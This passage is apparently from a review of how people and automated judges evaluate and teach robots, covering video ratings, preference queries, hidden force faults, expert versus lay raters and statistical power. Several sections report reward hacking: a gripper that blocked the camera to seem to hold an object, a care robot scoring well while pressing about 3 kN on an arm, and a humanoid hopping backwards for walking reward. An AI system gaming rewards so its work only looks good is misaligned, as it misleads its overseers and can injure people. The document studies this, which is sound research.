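Automated judges can also choose between videos. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of eight openly available models with the majority vote of three human annotators on 200 pairs. The models' choices agreed with that vote 82.9% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks and 91.9% in a simulation matched to a real robot. The policies in the matched simulation differed far more in ability, with success rates from about 2% to 65%, which probably made the choice easier.

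When Wang, Ruan and colleagues showed the same two videos in the opposite order, the models kept their choice in 91.5% of cases. When the two runs were similar, the models tended to favour whichever video was labelled A. Random ordering cancels this bias over many comparisons, but a single verdict on a similar pair may still depend on the order.

Judging finer points of quality is harder for these models. The best of the eleven that Navasardyan and colleagues tested gave exactly the right quality score for 58.0% of videos. The best results for the severity of harm and the number of retries were 57.1% and 58.4%, after adjusting for how common each answer was. GPT-6.1 Sol produced the reference labels, and people reviewed about half of them.

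Training an automated judge on expert ratings brings its rankings much closer to the experts'. Liu and colleagues found that a general-purpose model's ranking of runs had a correlation of only 0.01 with the experts' ranking. A judge they trained on expert ratings reached 0.81, and 0.71 on unfamiliar tasks and robot arms. An automated judge therefore depends on people who can recognise good work, and it learns whatever standard they apply.

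### Which videos to show

The software usually selects which comparisons a person sees. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and chose the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, so that each answer would be as informative as possible. These comparisons can still be tiresome for the person, who may see no sign that the robot is improving.

*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why users see little progress even though the software is learning. The most informative question offers movements that the software currently rates as equally good. As its estimate of the user's taste improves, these questions increasingly show mediocre movements. The alternative is to show small variations on the software's best guess, using a search method called CMA-ES. The movements then get better, but they can look so similar that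 people rank them almost at random.

Their own method, CMA-ES-IG, tries to avoid both problems:

1. It generates many movements around its current best guess.
2. It sorts them into three groups of similar movements and shows the one nearest the middle of each group.
3. The user ranks the three from worst to best.
4. It updates its estimate of the user's preferences and moves its best guess towards the movements that ranked highly.

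The software extends the formula for two videos to three by modelling the ranking as two choices, in which the user first picks the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. If the videos' totals are 2, 1 and 0, the user has a 67% chance of picking the best one first and then a 73% chance of ordering the other two correctly. Multiplying these gives a 49% chance of getting the whole ranking right, compared with 17% for a random order.

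Fourteen university students tried all three methods. They taught a robot arm how to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom how to express happiness, sadness or anger. Each could keep a favourite movement on the screen, a feature the researchers added after people in a pilot study wanted to refer back to earlier movements. A button also showed the movement that the software currently thought the user would like best. Afterwards, the students rated how well the robot had adapted to them and how easy the method was to use, both from 0 to 8, and ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best):

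| Method | Adaptation | Ease of use | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative questions | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |
| Variations on the best guess (CMA-ES) | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |

CMA-ES-IG did significantly better than both alternatives on adaptation and overall rank. It was also significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than the method with the most informative questions. The study was small, with 14 students, and Dennler and colleagues want to repeat it with people who have limited mobility and might rely on such a robot.

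The method people like best may not learn their preferences most accurately. In simulations with known preferences, asking the most informative questions gave better estimates when movements varied in only four ways, scoring 0.93 against 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG, where 1 is perfect. When movements varied in 32 ways, CMA-ES-IG did better, scoring 0.52 against 0.37. The students' handovers varied in four ways and Blossom's gestures in six, so the students may have preferred a method that estimated their preferences slightly less accurately. The researchers could not check this because they had no independent record of what each student wanted.

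## Faults that a video does not show

People who rate or compare robot videos can judge only what the camera recorded, such as where an arm went but not how hard it pressed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, includes a small study of how closely people's ratings of robot clips matched the simulator's measurements.

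### Rating the results of AI-written rewards

The researchers compared ways to automate reward design. In most of them, a language model reads a description of the task and writes several rewards in code. Software trains a simulated robot on each one and measures the result. The language model then revises the most successful reward, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards, usually eight in each of five rounds. Some methods picked the best reward by its benchmark score, while others used an automated judge that looked at frames from a video.

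To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained robots, covering 22 tasks. They rated completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way the rater expected) on five-point scales. The clips came in random order, with no sign of which method had produced them. They could pause a clip and let it repeat, but they couldn't rewind it.

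The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arm tasks, such as opening a drawer | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Simulated locomotion and similar control tasks | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Care tasks, such as feeding or scratching an itch | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
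| A humanoid walking or crawling | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

It is easy to see whether a drawer is open, but harder to judge by eye how far a robot has travelled, which often determined the score in the locomotion tasks. The care tasks required the tool to touch the right place with suitable force. Raters saw the arm reach the person and hold a plausible position, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the skin. Their ratings were much more generous than the benchmark's scores.

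The correlation for the care tasks is uncertain because the clips came from only five tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.76, so the true correlation could be close to the one for the arm tasks.

Both people rated 24 of the clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. As in the larger annotation projects, people agreed more about whether a robot had finished than about how well it had behaved. They gave the same completion rating only 42% of the time, but their ratings differed by just over half a point on average. Two people watching the same video can still agree on a wrong rating.

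### Three thousand newtons on a patient's arm

In one care task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. A robot trained on an AI-written reward earned at least 75% of the reference reward, the benchmark's own hand-written formula. At one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark for these tasks, sets the target force for scratching at 3 newtons, so the robot pressed about a thousand times too hard. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, list the international limits for robots that work beside people as 150 newtons on the upper arm and 160 on the lower arm. They also pressed a probe slowly against the arms of 40 healthy young men. Three quarters of the men reached the most pain they could bear by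 191 to 315 newtons, depending on the spot. Assistax models bodies as simple rigid shapes so that it runs fast, so its force figure is only a rough guide to the force on a real arm, but the robot was far outside any safe range.

The formula for the reference reward shows how such a robot can still score well. Apart from a cost for motor effort, the reward at each step is

r = exp(−d² / 0.1) + 4 · g(v / 0.1) · g(f / 3), where g(x) = x · exp(−x)

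Here d is the distance to the itch in metres, v is the speed of the tool in metres per second and f is the force in newtons. The second term counts only within 10 centimetres of the itch. The function g has a maximum of about 0.37, when x is 1, so a robot on the right spot with the ideal speed and force scores 1 + 4 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 1.54.

At 3,000 newtons, g(f / 3) is practically zero, so the robot gets practically no reward for scratching in that step, but it still gets 1 for being in the right place. The formula does not score a painful force lower than no contact. Since an attempt lasts 1,000 steps, a one-step spike lowers the total score by less than 0.04% of the highest possible total.

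Assistax has a separate reward for the person's preferences, and the robot scored poorly on it. By default, this reward is highest for forces between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons and lower outside that range. It is already almost zero at 10 newtons, so it hardly distinguishes a firm press from one that could injure someone.

People can misjudge a robot because they don't know what to look for, or because the video leaves out information they need. Training in robotics can help with the first problem, but even a roboticist can't see a force that the video doesn't show. The raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* were researchers who knew the tasks better than most people, and they still had trouble judging care tasks from video.

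No lay people rated the same clips, so the study does not show that they would have done equally well. A roboticist might be more likely to realise that force matters and ask for the sensor log. But if a roboticist and a lay person both have only the video, the lay person's failure to spot excessive force is poor evidence of a lack of skill.

Lay viewers do form opinions about force from video. In *Design and Evaluation of a Hair Combing System* (Dennler, Shin and colleagues, 2021), 30 people watched videos of a robot arm combing a wig. Fifteen comments were complaints about too much force, while six described the robot as gentle. Some of this disagreement may come from different ideas of what counts as gentle, which only the person whose hair is being combed can settle.

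Camera angle can also hide a fault. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to put its gripper between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

The gripper learned this trick from people's approval, so hidden faults are more serious during training than in a one-off inspection. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically for language models. If evaluators see everything that matters and their choices follow a standard model of human error, software can work out the true reward from their feedback. If they see only part of what happened, training can favour behaviour that merely looks good. A care robot, for example, could learn to hold a reassuring pose while pressing too hard.

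Automated judges have the same difficulty. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Claude Opus 5 rated completion from video. On clips with high benchmark scores, its ratings differed from the scores by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. It had also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed the poor angle, and the researchers rendered those clips again from a better one.

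An interface should therefore let raters say that they can't tell. The two researchers did so 13 times, and the analysis left those answers out. Their stated confidence was a less reliable guide to accuracy. High-confidence ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.32 for medium confidence and 0.27 for low. With so few ratings, these differences could be due to chance.

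### High scores for bad walking

A low correlation between people's judgements and a benchmark doesn't show which is wrong. The benchmark for the care tasks measured contact that people couldn't see, but people watching the humanoid saw something the benchmark didn't measure.

Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, scoring them 2 out of 5 or lower. Some flailed wildly when they were supposed to walk or crawl. Across all the humanoid clips, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73.

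The reference reward for walking combines an upright posture, a forward speed close to one metre per second and low motor effort. These are reasonable signs of walking, but a robot can show them without taking anything like a normal step. To check that the learning process wasn't the only cause, the researchers wrote two movement programs by hand. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

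The score measured the quantities in its formula accurately, but those quantities didn't capture what people mean by walking. The raters' judgement was the better measure for anyone who wanted the robot to walk, though someone who cared only about getting it from one place to another might accept a backwards hop. Part of the correlation may still be low because a flailing robot's speed is hard to estimate by eye.

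Robots other than the humanoid also did their jobs strangely. Across all tasks, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings received low ratings for naturalness. An interface that collected only completion ratings would have missed these 11 cases.

The researchers acknowledge that the study is small and that two of its own authors, who rated the clips, may not represent people in general. These two knew what the study was for, but not which method had produced each clip. The researchers defend their conclusion about naturalness by arguing that most people would probably agree that these movements were unnatural. That is plausible for the humanoid, since everyone knows what walking looks like and the ratings were almost unanimous. It is less convincing for the arm and care tasks, where the raters were highly confident in only 60% and 47% of their naturalness ratings.

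### Supplying the missing information

One remedy is to show the judge measurements as well as video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends this for automated judges, for example by giving them the robot's speed when the task depends on it. One of the researchers' own methods gave its judge readings of the robot's state, and it outperformed the earlier method it was based on. However, it also differed from that method in four other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the readings helped. Its robots were still not consistently both successful and natural in the care and humanoid tasks.

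*FailBench* (2026), a test of AI models that judge whether robots have succeeded, provides similar evidence. Directing the models to the relevant part of the picture improved their judgements but did not enable them to infer physical contact from visual information. The paper's proposals for future work include adding force and sound recordings.

The evidence that touch readings help robots learn is better. *TaRL* (2026) derives a reward from touch sensor recordings of demonstrations. This reward reflects how firm a grip is and whether the force points the right way, which rewards based on images miss. Combining touch and images worked better still. In *SwapBot* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a robot with ordinary kitchen tools learned to brush sauce onto tofu, move it to a pot and cut it in two. It completed the whole task in 60% of attempts when its policy used both touch readings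 and cameras, and in 35% with cameras alone.

The nearest tests with people had them operate a robot rather than rate it. Zhang and colleagues asked twelve people, from beginners to experts at remote control, to brush and cut with a robot's tools. The participants generally did better with SwapBot than with an ordinary controller. One version of SwapBot showed them the contact forces on a screen, but SwapBot also let them steer with a matching tool, such as a knife to control a knife, so the force display may account for only part of the improvement.

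*Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (2026) compared several ways of telling operators how hard a robot hand was gripping. The type of feedback significantly affected their average grip force. Most participants preferred to feel pressure on their own thumb and index finger, and this feedback also reduced the force they used. A colour signal on a virtual gripper responded quickly, but one participant complained that "now I have to pay attention to both" the object and the hand. A force reading beside a video could divide a rater's attention in the same way.

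More cameras can help when one view is blocked. In *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), an automated judge was right about task completion 83.9% of the time with one view and 92.8% with several. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) found a smaller benefit in three tasks with a real arm. An automated judge's progress estimates had a rank correlation with the reference labels of 0.844 to 0.849 with either camera alone, and 0.869 when the researchers averaged the two estimates. Neither paper measured how much a second view would help a person. A second view would probably have exposed the gripper that only seemed to hold an object, but more cameras would not measure the force on a patient's arm.

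Patients can often feel faults that a video does not show. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that uses patients' reports of what they feel while it helps with tasks such as washing them in bed. The arm has touch sensors along its length and keeps a separate force limit for each part of the person's body. If the person says "my stomach hurts a bit", the software slightly lowers the limit for the abdomen.

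Easing the pressure on the stomach may increase it on the shoulder, because the arm can touch several places at once. The robot moves away from the person and tries out different priorities in a simulation before it continues, which spares the person a series of uncomfortable experiments. The person only has to say where the pressure is wrong and roughly by how much, and doesn't need to know how the arm should move.

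Madan and colleagues tested the system with eight people who had no visible mobility limitations, and report that it adapted to their preferences while still doing its task. Patients who have little feeling in an arm, or who can't speak up in time, could not warn the robot as these participants could, so for them it would need a safe force limit from the start.

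## Lay people and roboticists tested side by side

Most of the experiments so far tested lay people alone or compared them with a computer program. The kitchen repair study had no roboticists, and the raters in the 2026 study of care-robot videos were all researchers. Testing whether robotics training improves judgement requires lay people and roboticists to judge or teach the same robot. A few studies have done this, although their "experts" range from the inventors of a method to people who had used an interface once.

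### Rating the same robot

Ghadami, Taghimohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Reacting like Humans*, programmed NAO, a small humanoid robot, to act startled. When it detects a sudden loud noise, it raises its arms, turns towards the sound and names the object that probably made it. In an online survey, the researchers showed three videos of this, each about 40 seconds long, to two groups of 35 people. The experts were master's and PhD students researching robotics or AI, and the lay group had no academic knowledge of either. Everyone answered ten questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

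The groups differed significantly on three questions, and each time the students gave the higher score:

| Question | Robotics and AI students | Lay people | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| How successful was the robot's strategy for finding the sound? | 4.57 | 4.06 | 0.02 |
| How close was that strategy to human behaviour? | 3.96 | 3.33 | 0.03 |
| Can you imagine that NAO is a living being? | 3.11 | 2.28 | 0.03 |

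Ghadami and colleagues suggest that lay people expect more of robots because of films, while roboticists know how hard such a task is, but they did not ask anyone what they had expected. *The Beatbots* (2025), about a quartet of drumming robots, describes the opposite. Researchers who talked to the audience before the show noted that roboticists expected more of the robots than other people did. The others started out sceptical and ended up more enthusiastic about how the robots moved. These conversations were informal, so this study does not settle the question either.

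Musical training had a clearer effect on the Beatbots' audience. No music expert reported enjoying the music, while the other listeners consistently liked it. All the music experts also thought people could not reproduce the performance exactly, and the five listeners who strongly believed people could were all non-experts. Knowledge of drumming may matter more than knowledge of robots when people judge a drumming robot.

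The NAO survey has no ground truth, so a higher score doesn't show better judgement. Its three significant results are also weaker evidence than they appear to be. If two groups don't differ, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold still have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005 here, and none of the three results would pass.

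The group sizes are also in doubt. The students' published average for one question is 3.357, but 35 whole-number scores can't have that average, because a total of 117 points gives 3.343 and 118 gives 3.371. The published averages and test results fit 28 students and 18 lay people instead.

A larger survey could have provided a second comparison, but its published results pool everyone's answers. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) recorded a wheeled robot moving among people in a laboratory and showed 70 respondents overhead animations of 24 runs. The respondents rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was and how well it anticipated collisions. In all eight situations, their ratings clearly separated the runs that the researchers expected to be the most and least considerate. Almost half of the respondents had little knowledge of robotics and about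 30% had a lot, but we don't know whether the two groups saw the robot differently.

### Teaching the same robot

Studies of teaching can measure what the robot learned, which is a better test than opinions. In the household-object experiment by Ayub and colleagues, students with robot-programming experience showed the robot more images but did not teach it significantly better (p = 0.487). They showed the extra images mainly to the version of the robot that forgot earlier lessons. In the fifth session with that version, they showed about 11 images per object, while the others showed about three.

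This effort probably failed because the forgetful software trained only on the current session's objects, so more pictures of a new mug could not help it recognise an old cup again. Teaching the old objects again would have been more promising, but only six of the 40 participants ever did so. Ayub and colleagues suggest that people who can program robots may still be unfamiliar with robots that learn over several sessions.

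In the study by Bobu and colleagues, the experts were the researchers. The 12 technically trained users taught a simulated arm three features: its height above a table, its distance from a laptop and its distance from a person. For each feature, they used a mouse to drag the arm through ten example movements. The researchers recorded 20 examples per feature and drew 12 random sets of ten from them to compare with the 12 users. Those sets show how much the result depends on the choice of examples, but not how much experts differ from one another.

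The gap between the users' features and the researchers' was not significant, but Bobu and colleagues still tested whether it mattered. They gave the robot two features in advance and let it learn a third from the users. The resulting reward was closer to the true one than that of a standard method, which learned from the researchers' own demonstrations on a real arm. Using the researchers' demonstrations favoured the standard method, but the researchers also supplied the corrections that told the robot how to weigh the users' features. When the robot had to learn all its features from users, the advantage over the standard method was less clear.

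The better teachers in this group, those who beat the average on all three features, were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result (p = 0.001). Some participants blamed the interface for their difficulties. One said they had a good idea of what to show the arm but "found it frustrating doing that with a mouse".

Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, examined how people give partial credit. They used the card game Set, in which a player has to find three cards that are either all the same or all different on each of four features: number, shape, colour and fill. A robot following a script pointed to three cards at a time, and 36 people scored each choice from 1 to 10. They could see the solution on their own screen, so they only had to decide how bad the mistake was.

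The researchers described each person's scoring with a formula:

score = b + β_c · c + β_f · f

Here c is the number of chosen cards that belong to the solution, f is the number of features on which the choice obeys the rules, and b is a constant. Suppose the robot picks two of the three correct cards, but the third card makes the choice break the rules on every feature. Someone who scores by c will rate this choice fairly well, while someone who scores by f will rate it poorly. Scores depended significantly on c alone for nine people, on f alone for seven and on both for 20. On average, the formulas explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores, so people were mostly consistent.

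Georgiou and colleagues then used each person's formula to score ten million simulated choices, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. The networks had to find the solution among eight cards, where a random guess is right about 2% of the time. The best network solved all 1,000 new boards and the worst solved 3.2% of them. The gap may be this large because f depends only on the three chosen cards, while working out c requires finding the solution first.

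Twelve of the 36 people said they knew machine learning well or fairly well. Their networks did not differ significantly from those of the other 24 (p = 0.13), and familiarity with AI or with the game made no significant difference either. Georgiou and colleagues warn developers not to assume that people who understand the technology or the task will teach it better. Their advice is sensible, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that the groups taught equally well. The networks learned from formulas fitted to people's scores rather than the scores themselves, so the experiment leaves out any effect of slips and changes of mind.

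### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A high p-value in a significance test means that the observed difference would not be very surprising if the groups were really the same. The same data may also be compatible with a large real difference, especially when there are few participants. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, writes that researchers often wrongly conclude from a nonsignificant result that an effect is absent.

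The card-game study, for example, compared 12 people who knew machine learning with 24 who didn't. If we pair each person in one group with each person in the other, we get 288 pairs, and we can calculate from the test statistic that one group had the better network in about 65% of them. If the groups were equally good, that figure would be about half. The published figures don't show which group did better, and the difference could be due to chance, but it is hardly evidence that the groups were equal.

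The number of participants determines how large a difference a study is likely to detect. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, a standard test at the 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where d is measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people's results vary. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance. With 35 people in each group, d is about 0.7. If lay people really scored 0.7 standard deviations lower than roboticists, the average lay person would do worse than about three quarters of the roboticists, and the study would still miss the difference one time in five. It would miss a difference of 0.3 about three times in four.

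Most of the comparisons were smaller than that:

| Comparison | Group sizes | Difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| NAO videos, group sizes as described | 35 and 35 | 0.7 |
| NAO videos, group sizes that fit the averages | 28 and 18 | 0.9 |
| Navigation survey, if split by knowledge | about 35 and 21 | 0.8 |
| Teaching household objects | 24 and 16 | 0.9 |
| Scoring the card game | 24 and 12 | 1.0 |

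*Gesture First, LLM-Assisted Voice Complement* (2025) shows the same problem in a study of people controlling a robot by gesture and voice. Non-roboticists reported visibly more mental demand and effort than roboticists, but the differences were not significant. This does not show that the system was equally demanding for both groups.

To support a claim of equality, researchers need an equivalence test instead. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that this test can show that a difference is too small to matter, although no statistical procedure can confirm that it is exactly zero. Researchers first have to decide how large a difference would matter. In studies of back pain, for example, patients who mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line begin to feel "slightly better" after a change of about 9 millimetres, so a smaller difference between two treatments may not be important. For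 robot supervisors, the limit might be one extra missed failure per hundred runs.

Lakens recommends using two one-sided tests. If δ is the smallest difference that matters, one test has to rule out a true difference of −δ or lower, and the other has to rule out +δ or higher. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

The NAO survey fails such a test on a question where the groups seemed to agree. When asked how closely the robot's behaviour resembled that of a frightened person, the 28 students gave an average of 3.36 on a five-point scale and the 18 lay people 3.17 (p = 0.51). The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to +0.7 points, so if a difference of half a point matters, the survey can't rule it out.

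An equivalence test also needs many participants. If the groups are truly equal, the number of people required in each group for an 80% chance of demonstrating it is about

n = 17.1 / δ²

with δ in standard deviations. Ruling out differences of 0.5 or more takes about 69 people per group, and ruling out 0.3 takes about 190. With 35 per group, researchers could expect to rule out only differences of 0.7 or more. It would be difficult to recruit 190 roboticists, but researchers can gain precision in another way, by having each person judge many runs, since a person's average over 50 runs is steadier than a single rating.

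### Where experience made a difference

Some studies found differences despite their small samples. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. They were staff and PhD students at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and at Monash University. Eleven were novices with little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations. Another 11 knew something about AI and robotics but had never used this simulator, and the other five were highly experienced, having used it for one to five years.

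Each person watched the robot on four missions and could step in once per mission by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The robot's movements up to that moment were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same problems. In one mission it got stuck in a narrow tunnel, and in another it struggled with a slope. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnels the robot explored after each person's help.

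Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to clear signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while more experienced people gave it time to free itself. The robot explored significantly more after help from either of the more experienced groups than it did with no help, but the difference was not significant after help from novices (p = 0.13). Novices and the middle group sometimes sent the robot back into the narrow tunnel that had caused the trouble, while the experienced group steered it away.

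To help a robot that has stopped, a person therefore has to notice the stop and also judge whether the robot will recover and where it can safely go next. Those judgements require some idea of how the robot works. Novices did not seem to realise that they lacked this understanding. Among the 19 people who answered the question, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the middle group.

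Even help from experienced people was not always useful. In the third mission, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its one real mistake came near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

This is the best evidence that technical experience improves a person's feedback, because it measures what the robot did afterwards. The middle group's advantage can't have come from years of practice with the simulator. But only five participants were experienced. The analysis also treated all 108 missions as independent, although each person did four, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

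A little practice with an interface may also help. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, 21 newcomers and ten people who had used the system once before drew traffic rules on a map of a factory, such as one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. On average, these rules made the robot's trips take 81% longer than they would have without rules. The participants then compared pairs of routes up to 20 times, and the software relaxed the rules they were willing to see broken. This reduced the extra time to 55%.

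The two groups' first sets of rules had similar median effects, but the newcomers' rules varied more, and some slowed the robot drastically. Revising the rules through a series of simple comparisons helped the newcomers significantly more (p < 0.01) and made the groups' results much more alike. The repeat users were not necessarily roboticists, though, and a rule that slows the robot may still be good if it protects pedestrians.

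Practice with a robot can change people's opinions of it as well as their skill. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, a pilot study of people wearing a robotic exoskeleton, participants found its movements more comfortable, natural and smooth in the last trial than in the first, whichever walking pattern it used. The study followed the same wearers over time and did not compare beginners with experienced wearers, but if experienced wearers do rate an exoskeleton more highly, they may simply be used to it.

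### What robotics training might add

These comparisons may mean that robotics training adds little to judging everyday behaviour. This is plausible because the tasks mostly drew on knowledge that everyone has. People know how a startled person moves, and they can see whether a robot has pointed to the apple or the banana. The teaching experiments are better evidence for this than the NAO survey because they measured learning. They are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from training, but they make a very large one unlikely for tasks of this kind.

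Alternatively, training may help with problems that these tasks did not include. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and looked at an object, such as a bottle or a fork, to make a robot arm carry out a task with it. Some regularly worked with robot arms, and others had no experience with robots. The researchers interviewed them afterwards without a fixed list of questions.

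People without experience mostly made positive comments and talked about the tasks. They noticed that the fork stopped too far from the mouth or at the wrong height, and one feared the robot would overfill a glass. People who worked with robot arms talked more about the machine, pointing out that the gripper had no pressure sensors and could crush a hand, and that the emergency stop was too far from the user. They also mentioned shaky movements and that the arm once accidentally touched the bottle on its way to another object.

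The bottle did not fall, so a rating of task success would not have recorded that contact. Someone who works with robot arms may recognise it as a near miss, because the same movement could knock over a full glass next time. Shaky movement can also be an early sign of a loose or worn part. But the lay participants' comments about the fork were just as relevant to a person who has to eat from it, so a designer would need to hear from both groups.

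These were spontaneous remarks, and the lay participants might have spotted the same hazards if asked to look for them. They had safety concerns of their own, and Fischer-Janzen and colleagues write in their discussion that this group voiced them especially often. The experienced group mistakenly praised the robot's object recognition. The robot had none, and an experimenter was watching where people looked and starting the movements by hand.

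Short experiments can hardly test for rare failures or wear. A fault that occurs once in 500 runs has only about a 4% chance of appearing in a session of 20, and a joint that wears out over months will not do so in an hour. A scripted robot shows only the mistakes its designers put into the script. Researchers could test the second reading by planting such faults in a long series of otherwise normal runs, with a log as ground truth. Both groups would watch the same runs and report anything that worried them, first without guidance and then with a short checklist of what to look for. If the checklist closed the gap between them, roboticists' advantage would lie mainly in knowing where to look, and a designer could build that guidance into an interface.

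## A teacher, a fitness instructor and home residents train robots

Domain experts may make up for a lack of robotics training with their knowledge of the robot's task. Researchers have let such experts, or people standing in for them, teach robots meant for a classroom, a gym and a home. However, the "teacher" of the classroom robot was a psychology PhD student, and the "residents" who taught the home robot did not live with it.

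### A tutor that asks before it acts

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, worked with children aged 8 to 10 at two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Each child played a touchscreen game about food webs and had to keep ten animals alive by moving them to their food. A NAO robot tutor sat on the other side of the screen. It could congratulate or encourage the child, repeat the rules, draw attention to an animal or move an animal closer to something it eats. Counting every combination of animals and remarks, the robot had 655 possible actions. The software represented each moment of the game with 210 numbers, such as how much energy each animal had left.

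A supervisor sat out of the child's sight with a tablet that showed the same game. The method, called SPARC, works as follows:

1. At first, the robot offers no help of its own. The supervisor picks an action on the tablet and marks what it depends on, such as the mouse and the wheat, and the robot carries it out.
2. The software stores the action, the marked details of the situation and a reward of +1.
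3. Twice a second, it compares the current situation with its stored examples and looks for an action that the supervisor wanted in a similar one.
4. If the match is good enough, the action appears on the tablet as a proposal.
5. The supervisor can approve the proposal, cancel it or choose another action instead. If she does nothing, the robot goes ahead after a short delay.
6. Approval adds another example with a positive reward, and cancellation adds one with a reward of −1.

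To make the robot autonomous, the researchers replace the supervisor with a program that accepts every proposal.

In one session, the robot proposed congratulating a child, but the supervisor had it move the dragonfly towards the fly instead. Later she had it move the mouse towards some wheat, and about six seconds after that the child fed the wheat to the mouse. Unlike a trainer with a reward button, she could judge an action before it happened, so she could stop a bad suggestion before it affected the child. She also didn't have to steer the robot, as someone who takes control of a moving robot does.

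The supervisor understood human cognition but knew little about machine learning. She practised in two sessions, after which the researchers reset the software. They told her nothing about how it learned or how well she was teaching. She didn't know their hypotheses either, though she later became a co-author.

Seventy-five children took part, 25 in each of three groups. One group had a passive robot that only gave the initial instructions, another had the supervised robot, and the third had the autonomous robot, which had learned from the 25 supervised sessions, a little over three hours of teaching.

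The autonomous robot matched the supervisor's timing well, with about the same delay between a child feeding an animal and each type of action. It matched the frequency of actions less well, with clear differences for four of the five types it regularly used. Children with either active robot discovered more of the correct links between animals and food than children with the passive one. Senft (2018) reports in *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* that the game measures improved by 10 to 30%.

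The children's test results did not improve in the same way. With the passive robot, they gained on average 12% of the knowledge they had lacked beforehand, compared with 11% with the supervised robot and 14% with the autonomous one. These differences could easily be due to chance. Senft and colleagues also acknowledge that a hand-written program, or even random actions, might have done as well as the taught behaviour, since they compared it only with a robot that offered no help.

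### Cancelling good suggestions

The researchers expected the supervisor to have less to do as the robot learned. But the numbers of proposals she accepted and rejected, and of actions she started herself, stayed roughly constant over the 25 sessions. Her diary helps explain why. In the third session, she wrote that she was cancelling everything to avoid inappropriate suggestions. By the thirteenth, she had noticed that the robot often made good suggestions and that she was "auto-skipping them". Later she found the robot easy to control, but still tended to stop it carrying out valid suggestions.

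Her feedback was therefore less accurate than her judgement. She could see that a suggestion was good and still cancel it, mainly because the robot made proposals too often and sometimes left her too little time to evaluate them. The software counted each cancellation as disapproval, so anyone measuring the robot's ability by her rejections would have underestimated it.

### A coach for new runners

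The tutor's supervisor met each child once, but *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to a longer relationship. A fitness instructor taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to coach people through Couch to 5km, a British health service programme for new runners. The programme has 27 sessions over nine weeks, which build from short runs and walks to 30 minutes of running.

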